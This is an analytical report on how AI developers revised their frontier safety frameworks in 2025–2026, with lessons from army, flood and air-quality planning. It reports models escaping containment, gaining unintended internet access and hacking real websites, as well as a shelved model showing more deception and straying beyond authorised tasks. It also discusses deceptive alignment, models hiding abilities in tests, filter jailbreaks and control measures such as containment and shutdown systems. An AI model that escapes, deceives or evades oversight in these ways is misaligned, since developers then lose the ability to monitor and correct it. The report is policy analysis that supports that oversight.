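The changes so far have been stricter, including wider monitoring, stronger isolation of research systems and temporary pauses in some training. OpenAI put them into practice before it had a revised text. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the Critical rating. A company facing an emergency should act before it edits a document, but outsiders then have to piece together the current rules from blog posts.

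### Google DeepMind's three revisions

Google DeepMind's first revision, in February 2025, recommended a level of security for each capability threshold. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) says the company drew on "wider research" for these recommendations. The company recommended particularly high levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research, because their uncontrolled spread could make it much harder for society to manage the pace of AI development.

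The company called these levels a minimum for the whole field and warned that one developer's security achieves much less if others don't match it. A year later, Anthropic separated its own duties from the industry's, but doing so required it to withdraw a promise, which is probably one reason its change drew more criticism.

The same revision introduced measures against deceptive alignment, the risk that a model deliberately undermines human control. Google DeepMind proposed automated monitoring, but predicted that it wouldn't be enough if models became much better at the kind of reasoning needed to undermine control. The company came close to saying what evidence would lead it to revise the framework, since it stated an assumption and what would make it false.

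Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, added a requirement for a safety case for large internal deployments of models that could accelerate AI research to potentially destabilising levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presents this as preparation for "potential future scenarios" and does not say that the existing monitoring had become inadequate for any model.

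Version 3.0 also added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, if severe additional harm would be expected to result. Flynn and colleagues say the change builds on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people, but they report no results from that research.

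The two companies could agree on all the facts and still disagree here because their criteria differ. Google DeepMind considers how much harm to expect, so harm that builds up slowly can count. OpenAI also requires the harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. If a study showed that chatbots shift many votes, and that a vigorous public campaign can shift them back, both companies might keep their positions.

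In April 2026, Google DeepMind added lower "tracked capability levels" in some areas to version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, to help it spot less extreme risks sooner. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had given up roughly this ability when it dropped its Low and Medium risk levels. Google DeepMind did not cite any incident or missed warning as a reason for adding the new levels.

### What the "2x" made testable

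A small edit made Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research harder to test. In version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if AI progress substantially accelerated, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates".

Under the first wording, an outsider needed to estimate two rates, one for 2020–2024 and one for the present. If the present rate was 2.2 times the earlier one, and AI was the cause, that would be classification evidence, and the company could hardly deny that a model had crossed the threshold.

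With a specific figure, evidence could also show that the threshold was set too low or too high. If progress ran at 2.2 times the old rate for two years and the company's testing and safeguards kept up comfortably, a threshold of double the old rate would look too low. If the safety teams were already falling behind at 1.4 times the old rate, it would look too high. Under the newer wording, the company could respond that 2.2 times wasn't yet "substantial" in the first case, and that 1.4 times already was in the second.

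The baseline is a separate problem because "historical" doesn't specify a period. Suppose the rate of progress was steady until 2024 and then rose by 30% a year. The table compares that rate with the fixed baseline and with the average of the three preceding years.

| Year | Rate of progress | Compared with 2020–2024 | Compared with the previous three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
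| 2025 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 2026 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.54 |
| 2027 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1.65 |
| 2028 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 1.65 |

Progress reaches more than double the fixed baseline in 2027. If the baseline moves, progress would stay at 1.65 times the baseline for as long as the rate keeps rising by 30% a year, and would never double it. Google DeepMind may well mean the fixed baseline, but the text allows either reading.

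The first wording also had weaknesses, since the doubling was only an example and estimates of AI progress vary a good deal. If the company found that nobody could measure the rate well enough, it had a fair reason to remove the number. Flynn and colleagues say instead that they sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous measures. That could describe a clearer focus, but it doesn't explain why they removed the figure and the dates. Anthropic, by contrast, defined its doubling in more detail in 2026.

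The table applies the same questions to the main changes at both companies.

| Revision | Change | Evidence cited | Named beforehand? | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Tests follow releases instead of compute | Reasoning advances | Only as a reason to test | Mixed |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Persuasion dropped | None | No | Looser |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Low and Medium removed | Levels not used in practice | No | Mixed |
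| OpenAI, version 2 | Clause on rivals added | None | No | Looser |
| OpenAI, 2026 rewrite | More monitoring and isolation | Hugging Face incident, Astra's abilities | Partly | Stricter so far |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 | Security level for each threshold | "Wider research" | No | Stricter |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 | Safety cases for some internal use | None specific | Partly | Stricter |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 | Manipulation added | Its own research, without results | No | Stricter |
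| Google DeepMind, 3.0 | "2x" and 2020–2024 removed | None | No | Looser |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 | Lower tracked levels added | None specific | No | Stricter |

### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Meta's most important change resembles OpenAI's. Its first framework ruled out releasing a model rated high risk until Meta had reduced the risk to moderate. Under version 2, from April 2026, Meta can release such a model once it has validated the safeguards. The two rules may have much the same effect if the safeguards hold. Their effects could differ if Meta publishes a model's weights, because, as Google DeepMind noted in its 2025 update, anyone with the weights can remove most safeguards. To justify the change, Meta would therefore need evidence that safeguards hold up against users determined to defeat them. Meta published an account of the revision, but by Zhu's count it was very incomplete.

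Microsoft gave its regulatory obligations as the reason for discussing improvements to its framework every year instead of every six months. California law and the EU code require a review at least once a year, so they allowed this change but did not require it. Microsoft's changelog entry gives no sign that the more frequent discussions had been unproductive.

xAI gave no account of any of its revisions, so outsiders can only guess why it removed its limit on dishonesty in June 2026. Difficulty in complying is one possible cause, since its coding model had exceeded the limit almost at once. If the removal counts as a material modification under California law, xAI should have published its reason by the end of July.

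### Why companies revise

These five companies cite incidents less often than any other reason for their revisions. The only incident any of them has cited is the Hugging Face breach, which has so far led only to stricter rules. They cite research much more often but seldom say which finding they mean, so readers can't check whether it supports the change.

Law seems to have led OpenAI to put manipulation back into one of its documents, but it was also Microsoft's reason for meeting half as often. OpenAI, in its clause on rivals, and Google DeepMind, in its remarks on security, both refer to competition as part of a general argument about what one company can achieve alone.

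Of the developers that revised their frameworks, only Anthropic has discussed at any length its struggle to comply with its own rules. The others probably had similar trouble, since they were running similar tests on similar schedules. Anthropic's candour makes its revisions look more self-interested than those of companies that disclosed less, so other developers have little reason to be as open.

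The companies copy each other's rules. OpenAI credits Anthropic's policy with the idea for its reports on abilities and safeguards, and says Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria for tracking a risk. Thezvi traces one of these criteria, that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable, to Meta. If he is right that OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it failed this test, OpenAI based the decision on a criterion it had borrowed from Meta about two months after Meta published it.

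## What happened when new evidence arrived in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI learned several things about their models and safeguards that their frameworks had not prepared them for. They changed risk ratings, closed gaps and held models back, sometimes going further than the frameworks required, but they seldom changed the frameworks themselves. The table gives the outcomes of four cases.

| What the company learned | Rating or risk estimate | Safeguards and practice | Framework text |
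|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests of AI research ability could no longer tell models apart | "Low" in August, with less confidence than in February | New measurements of research inside the company | Old threshold dropped in February, its replacement reworded twice |
| Anthropic's biological filters had been off for contractors for 11 months | February's rating corrected from "very low" to "low" | Gap closed | No change |
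| Anthropic's progress was approaching double its old rate | Threshold declared met | Next model's training delayed | No change |
| OpenAI's models got past their containment, and one became dangerously good at hacking | First "Critical" rating | Pauses, stronger isolation, a shelved model | Rewrite announced but unfinished |

### Tests that every model passes

By February 2026, models got nearly everything right on most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model could do AI research by itself. A better model couldn't score noticeably higher on these saturated tests, so the results no longer showed how close it was to a threshold. When Anthropic decided on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, it wrote that such decisions now needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had expected this, and at the launch of the previous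 model, Opus 4.5, it had promised a report on the danger of sabotage for every clearly more capable model, so that it wouldn't have to rely on those assessments alone.

Later that month, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" in its first Risk Report. The rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

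The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, they would all have answered "Unlikely", and the result would have been a unanimous verdict that the model was below the threshold.

Eleven people chose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted the other five, and four of them also ended up below 50%, because they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic still reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR, which saw only summaries of the conversations, had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.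 But because Anthropic followed up only on the alarming answers, the follow-ups could not have corrected an employee who had underestimated the model.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence about the fifth person, and wrote a second version of its review on that basis.

METR agreed that the risk was very low because its own tests had found Opus 4.6 incapable of such research, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR (2026) added that it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic's rating was therefore probably right, but its method could have produced the same rating for a model above the threshold.

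METR also thought that Anthropic had asked the wrong question, because research could speed up enormously without being fully automated, for example if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. Anthropic's new policy had a threshold for this kind of acceleration, but the company's first report under that policy still relied mainly on the entry-level researcher standard, which the policy had just dropped.

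#### What the August report did about it

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. It rated the risk from automated research "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the rating as unchanged but held with noticeably less conviction. In February, Anthropic had used both "very low", in its summary table, and "low", in part of its reasoning, so whether the rating rose depends on which February term is used for comparison.

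Anthropic had changed the basis for the rating more than the rating itself, and now relied more on how fast its research was going. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's production systems, and that Anthropic thought this had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

The remaining test results were mixed. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%. On Anthropic's general index of ability, however, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month of normal progress. He suspects the index score is too low, because Anthropic may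 have specialised Model 2 for internal work.

METR also reviewed this report, with much more access to internal data. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. If so, Anthropic got the classification wrong in August even though it got the level of risk right.

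The problem extends beyond Anthropic. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure in the models METR tests publicly.

In the spring, METR recommended that Anthropic report earlier signs of progress, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs. The company has since proposed three measurements in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: the share of its AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. These are harder to saturate than a set of tasks. But the policy doesn't use any of them as a threshold, so Anthropic hasn't said what values would lead it to act.

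The terms of outside review also improved. In the spring, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review. It still had that power over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review of another section of the August report, though it made no redactions. For the November reviews, the stated terms let Anthropic redact confidential information and let METR disclose that Anthropic had done so.

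### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's main protection against people who want help with biological weapons is a set of filters, called classifiers, that read exchanges with a model and block dangerous content. Anthropic first deployed models with this protection in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms during that period, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. These figures come from the August Risk Report, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

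The cause was a software setting meant for internal use, which turned off both blocking and logging, so no logs reached anyone who might have noticed. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that the filters exist to stop. Anthropic wrote that before April a would-be attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

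To find out whether anyone had done so, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that people had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Contractors' red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Other contractor work | 62 | All 62 |

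Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

That is fairly reassuring, but the check was least thorough where Anthropic thought an attacker could have hidden. A malicious red-teamer's transcripts would look like all the other red-teaming transcripts, and staff read 30 of 378. Finding nothing in a random sample of 30 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 10%, or roughly 35 transcripts. The true number is probably zero or close to it, since few people try to build such weapons, but a small team could have read the other 348 in a few days. The review also relied on Sonnet 5 to flag the right conversations, which staff could have tested by reading some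 it had not flagged.

#### A corrected rating

In February Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In August it raised its rating for that earlier period to "low". It wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

Anthropic identified the mistake in its earlier assessment, explained how it had happened and stated what the rating should have been. Companies rarely do this. Normally a new assessment replaces the old one, and readers can't tell whether the danger has changed or the earlier assessment was mistaken. The Next Web found no rival that had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The disclosure is partly due to Anthropic's policy, which requires Risk Reports to describe departures like this one.

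Anthropic also concluded from the gap that other problems of the same kind were now more likely to exist without its knowledge. It had already learned of one in April, when an outsider told the company that a few contractors had obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. Anthropic shut off this access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters.

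Anthropic has issued three versions of the policy since April, and none of the changes it describes concerns where the filters must run. For known weapons, Anthropic asks developers to show that people can't do much more harm through "product surfaces" or stolen weights. A platform for contractors isn't clearly either. In the section on automated research, Anthropic does tell developers to account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than their products, and it could have put the same instruction in the section on weapons.

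#### A rating raised by someone else's accident

In the August report, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic thought its detailed arguments probably still supported "very low", but it raised the rating because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

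Some of those incidents involved Anthropic's models. According to Mowshowitz, the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a large review that it began after similar events at OpenAI.

This is a good example of new evidence changing an estimate. The incidents showed that Anthropic could miss a great deal of what its models were doing. Its argument that the models were safe relied on the company noticing, though the incidents didn't refute any particular step in that argument. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 write a review of the section, which it then published. According to the review, senior people disagreed about whether to raise the rating. The review also describes one redacted incident as among the most informative about alignment, and concludes that Anthropic could have published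 it in an abstract form.

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust didn't use its power to demand an outside review of this report, and thinks it should next time.

### Twice the old pace

In early November 2026, shortly before its initial public offering, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automated research. METR published its own investigation the same week. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

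An estimate with that range can't settle whether Anthropic had reached a threshold of two. The policy also compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly, so if AI was already helping in 2025, METR's baseline is too high and the true speed-up is larger than estimated.

Outsiders can't resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the material could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, since the evidence is about AI R&D acceleration. METR adds that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very uncertain how to combine it.

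Ajeya Cotra read the public version and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and hadn't seen the redacted parts. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra also works out what a doubling implies about the researchers.

If half of normal progress comes from more computing power and half from better algorithms, and AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement with the same computing power takes nine times as much work, because the square root of 9 is 3. Cotra allows for uncertainty in the first step and gets a range of about four to nine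 times as much work. She then raises her guess to about ten times, because the easier discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff say informally that AI makes them about twelve times as productive.

In April, Anthropic decided to define the threshold as doubled progress rather than doubled productivity, which by the same arithmetic made it much harder to meet. If researchers get through twice as much work, algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2), and overall progress is about 1.2 times normal. Anthropic would therefore have met a doubled-productivity threshold much earlier. By late September, according to Mowshowitz, its own estimate of the speed-up was already at least 1.5.

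#### Met by expectation

On 9 November, Anthropic published a safety report for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, judging with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors in a filing that the company had met it. The filing based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), who quotes the filing in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the report's and the filing's conclusions can both be true.

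The policy supports that reading, because the threshold counts as met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling. Deciding early is cautious and leaves time to prepare. In August Mowshowitz had predicted that if a company's model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way, the company would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. Anthropic instead declared the threshold met before it had a model that clearly met it. The decision committed Anthropic to much less than it would have a year earlier, though, because the policy's requirements have since been reduced.

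In mid-November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The table shows what Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attaches to this threshold.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Report on its safeguards in Risk Reports, with review by at least one outside expert | Required |
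| Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, better internal attempts to break the filters | Planned, through public goals that are not hard commitments |
| Security strong enough to stop most state hackers, and controls even on the chief executive | Recommended for the whole industry, with no promise to follow it alone |
| Delay until risk is contained | Required only if Anthropic is clearly far ahead, or if all its close rivals contain their own risks |
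| Postpone the next model | Not required |

The outside review is the most likely meaning of "activated", since it is the main duty that depends on this threshold alone.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would not start training its next flagship model until January, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (2026) reported. Amodei describes this and the company's other new steps as "voluntary and unilateral". The policy supports that description, because it has stated since April that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit, even if no rule requires it. Amodei said that the delay was meant to give the company time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it.

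Anthropic would have had less choice under its previous policy, which committed it to pause if it couldn't provide the safeguards that such a model required. It dropped that commitment in February and declared the threshold met less than nine months later.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay Anthropic chose instead would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic can also end the delay whenever it likes, without needing any new evidence first.

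A reason to revise the policy did emerge in the autumn. Anthropic had written in July that it might be sensible to add an earlier or more easily measured threshold. By November, METR thought it plausible that models had crossed the early warning level in July, and Anthropic had declared its main threshold met based on a forecast. An intermediate threshold, such as 1.5 times the old rate, would have given everyone some notice.

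### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI acted faster than Anthropic and with less guidance from its framework. Axios reported that on 18 August, after the Hugging Face breach and the first signs that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later.

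In a later, smaller containment failure, a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

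#### Had the framework foreseen any of this?

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework includes a guideline to stop further development at Critical until OpenAI specifies suitable safeguards. The August pause was similar, but OpenAI began it two weeks before the rating, on preliminary evidence, which was more cautious than the framework required. The pause also covered only some training, whereas the guideline covers further development in general.

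Once OpenAI had made the rating official, the guideline applied in full. OpenAI described the safeguards in the same announcement and went ahead with the release. It could reasonably argue that this description specified the safeguards and so immediately met the condition for resuming development. But the framework has no standard for Critical safeguards, so outsiders have nothing to compare the announcement with. OpenAI supplied the missing standard in a blog post and did not revise the framework.

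The September pause has a weaker basis in the text. When a safeguard seems not to work, version 2 requires only a review, which a meeting could have satisfied. OpenAI went well beyond that by stopping its most important training runs for eleven days.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have been made outside the framework. Version 2 sorts models mainly by capability and has no threshold for misalignment. But a model can be less trustworthy than its predecessor without being more capable, as apparently happened here. This is evidence for revising the framework's scope. If alignment results can stop a release, the framework should state which ones.

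#### New controls

*Managing frontier AI risk* describes the controls OpenAI had put in place by November. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live access to the internet and has its strongest models continually try to break out of containment. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also writes safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

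These controls address the failures fairly directly. A model got onto the internet, so training no longer has internet access. A review before staff use a model should also catch problems earlier in the kind of lightly monitored work that led to the Hugging Face breach. The 35-second limit is less informative because it is measured from when somebody gives the order to stop the model. Anthropic cut off its contractors within 90 minutes of learning that they had the key, but it took weeks to find out. For OpenAI too, detection time probably matters more than shutdown time, so a published target for detection would be more useful, though harder to meet.

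Together, the changes amount to a new safety policy for models in training, a subject that version 2 of the framework covers relatively little. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases, so they evidently have some effect. But the rules are in a description of current practice rather than in the framework. If OpenAI reconnected its training runs to the internet next spring, it would presumably not have to follow the procedure for changing the framework, and no redline of the framework would show the change.

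## What a framework that corrects its errors would need

To build a framework that corrects its own errors, a company would have to write down its assumptions, name the observation that would refute each one, and commit to a specific change if it makes that observation. Army planners, flood engineers, air-quality regulators and aircraft makers have all tried versions of this. Most promises of regular review had little effect, but a few programmes found serious mistakes in their own rules and fixed them.

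### Assumptions and signposts

RAND developed a method called assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when extending current trends had stopped being a good way to plan. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divide it into five steps:

- **Assumptions:** list the beliefs about the future that the plan depends on. A belief is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it.
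- **Vulnerabilities:** find plausible events within the planning period that would make an assumption false.
- **Signposts:** choose events or measurements that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable.
- **Shaping actions:** do what you can to keep the assumption true, or to make it fail if that would be better.
- **Hedging actions:** prepare for its failure. RAND recommends imagining a world in which the assumption has already failed and planning again for that world.

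This treatment would suit Google DeepMind's assumption that automated defence could limit the damage from a stolen model capable of cyberattacks. A signpost might be how long defenders take to fix a flaw after a model finds it. Google DeepMind could shape the outcome by helping defenders patch faster, and hedge against the assumption failing by building stronger security before it is needed.

Dewar and colleagues think the main difficulty with signposts is making sure they are unambiguous and nobody has faked them. An army has to worry that its enemies will fake signposts, and an AI developer also has to worry that its model will, since a model that hides an ability during tests would produce a false one.

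The method's first real use was Army 21, an exercise in planning the Army's doctrine up to 30 years ahead. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing in the short term could prove a planning method works. They call theirs a success because planners found it useful and Army staff working on doctrine and personnel had adopted it. That is a weak test, because planners can like a method even if its signposts never reveal a failing assumption.

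When the Army later asked RAND to apply the method to Force XXI, its next plan, the plan was still incomplete, so Leed, Isaacson and Dewar (1997) had to add a step that tried to connect its assumptions with the actions it recommended. Applying the method to most safety frameworks would probably require the same step, because companies seldom explain which belief supports which threshold.

### Triggers that leave enough time

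Planners need signposts to watch, but they also need to know when to act. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), Haasnoot, Kwakkel, Walker and colleagues add triggers, the signpost values at which planners take the next step. They also map several possible sequences of actions in advance, so planners can see which options each decision would close off.

The trigger has to come before the existing policy fails, because the next step takes time. Suppose a sea wall is adequate until the sea has risen 50 cm, and a replacement takes 20 years to build. Engineers have to start building when the sea has risen 30 cm if it rises 1 cm a year, but at 20 cm if the rise speeds up to 1.5 cm a year. An alert threshold likewise has to move when the pace changes.

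The Environment Agency's 2012 plan for London's flood defences, Thames Estuary 2100, is a real example. It left open what should eventually replace the Thames Barrier. Instead, the agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defences, and reviews the plan at set intervals. After the first ten-year review, it moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. The plan therefore worked at its first review, since new evidence led to a specific and expensive change. But sea level is much easier to measure than a model's ability to do research, and AI developers, unlike the agency, work to release dates.

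### Reviews that produce evidence

Regulators call their version planned adaptation. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a conference about the idea. It presents planned adaptation as a response to the "pacing problem", the difficulty of keeping regulation up to date with science, technology and society.

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, set two conditions for planned adaptation. A regulator must commit beforehand to re-evaluating a policy from scratch and must make a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that re-evaluation. They looked at 32 American initiatives to revise existing rules, mostly about health, safety and the environment, and only five met both.

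Six agencies or programmes had promised to review their rules every two, three or five years, but McCray and colleagues couldn't confirm that any of them had done so. In some other cases, regulators changed rules without gathering new evidence about their effects. The national highway safety agency published a series of studies of how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used these studies to adjust a rule.

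This suggests that grade 2 revision clauses, which promise only a scheduled review, may work poorly. A yearly review of a safety framework can easily become a meeting at which nobody has anything new to discuss.

The best of the five programmes was the Environmental Protection Agency's system for air-quality standards. Congress required a scientific review of each standard every five years. Agency researchers summarise what is known about a pollutant's effects on health, and a committee of outside specialists checks the summary. Policy officials consider whether to change the standard only after this check. This order is meant to stop officials from choosing science to support the standard they prefer.

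The agency repeatedly missed the five-year deadline and started several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. Even so, many standards changed, some becoming stricter and others looser. The standard for particulate matter (fine particles in the air) changed three times between 1980 and the survey.

The agency changed which particles it measured, as well as the amount it permitted. At first it measured all suspended particles, because the concern was visible black smoke. Studies then showed that smaller particles did more of the damage, so the agency switched to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later to particles under 2.5. If it had reviewed only whether the limit was too high or too low, it could have missed that it was measuring the wrong thing. Congress had also paid for a ten-year research programme aimed at the coming reviews, so the agency didn't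 have to wait for useful findings to appear by chance.

McCray and colleagues cite estimates that clean air rules accounted for about three-quarters of the benefits of all US regulation, and particulates for 90% of that, or roughly two-thirds of the total. Petersen, van der Sluijs and Tuinstra (2006), in *Anticipation and Adaptation in Particulate Matter Policy*, also attribute changes in EU policy on particulates to planned adaptation, so the approach isn't limited to US law.

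### Safety cases that stay open

A safety case can include reasons to doubt its own argument, which engineers call defeaters. Suppose a company argues that a model is safe to release because its filters block nearly all requests for help with weapons. One defeater would be a jailbreak that gets past the filters on most attempts. The company could then monitor an indicator, such as the share of test attacks that succeed each week, and set a level above which the argument no longer holds.

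*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez, Mathew and colleagues, 2024) adapts this idea from self-driving cars. The proposed system connects each indicator to the claims that depend on it. If an indicator passes its limit, software flags those claims and people decide whether the conclusion still stands. The paper demonstrates the system on a safety case template about cyberattacks, so it shows how the parts could fit together but not how well they would work at a company under pressure.

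Some older safety cases failed badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that it had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. He also found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. In late 2004, as they were finishing their work, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have served as a warning.

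The written safety case did not help because nobody treated it as something that could turn out to be false. If it had listed a burst duct as a defeater, the 2004 incident would at least have prompted a review of the relevant part of the argument. That might not have saved the aircraft, since somebody would still have had to act on the review.

### The parts of a revision clause

A clause reaches grade 5 on the six-step scale if it names an observation and the change that follows. Experience in these other fields suggests that a company needs several other things in place for the clause to work.

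A framework should first state the *assumption*, because the same observation can have several causes. If a company writes only that it will act when a model overshoots a threshold, it may later argue about whether the tests, the schedule or the threshold was at fault. The *refuting observation* should be one that two people with the same data would agree had happened. It also has to come early enough to leave time for a response, as the flood engineers' triggers do.

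*Who measures it* matters because the people who want to release a model shouldn't also decide whether the measurement counts. The air-quality system separates these jobs fairly well. A *deadline* gives outsiders something to enforce. Without a date in the law, opponents of the air-quality agency would have had little basis for their lawsuits.

The *change that follows* prevents a repeat of what happened at the highway agency, where studies led to no adjustments. It needn't be a complete new policy, but it should be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company has made it.

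The company also needs two *standards of proof*, one for tightening a rule and one for loosening it, because the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. If it tightens a rule unnecessarily, it loses time and money, but if it loosens one wrongly, it may release something that it can't take back. Suppose the second mistake is nine times as bad as the first. The expected harms are equal when the looser rule has a 10% chance of being unsafe, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1, so the company should loosen the rule only if it is at least 90% sure that this is safe. Strictly, by the same calculation, a 10% chance of danger is enough to justify tightening. With noisy measurements, though, a company that followed this exactly might have to tighten its rules after almost every round of tests, so a somewhat higher bar for tightening is reasonable.

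The last part is a *public record* of the measurement, the decision and the reasons. Several American presidents ordered agencies to review their old rules, but only the review under George H. W. Bush left a visible record of results. Nobody can learn much from the others, including whether they were worth doing.

### A worked clause

A company might test its models every six months and set its alert threshold at 50% of the capability threshold, because it assumes that scores on its capability measure will at most double between tests. The table gives a possible revision clause.

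| Part | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Our best models' results on the capability measure at most double in six months. |
| Refuting observation | The best estimate of the doubling time falls below six months. |
| Who measures | An outside tester, using results it has collected or checked itself. |
| Deadline | The tester reports within 30 days of each round, and we make the change within another 30 days. |
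| Change | We lower the alert threshold to match the new pace, or test as often as the measure doubles. |
| Proof needed to tighten | The best estimate is enough. |
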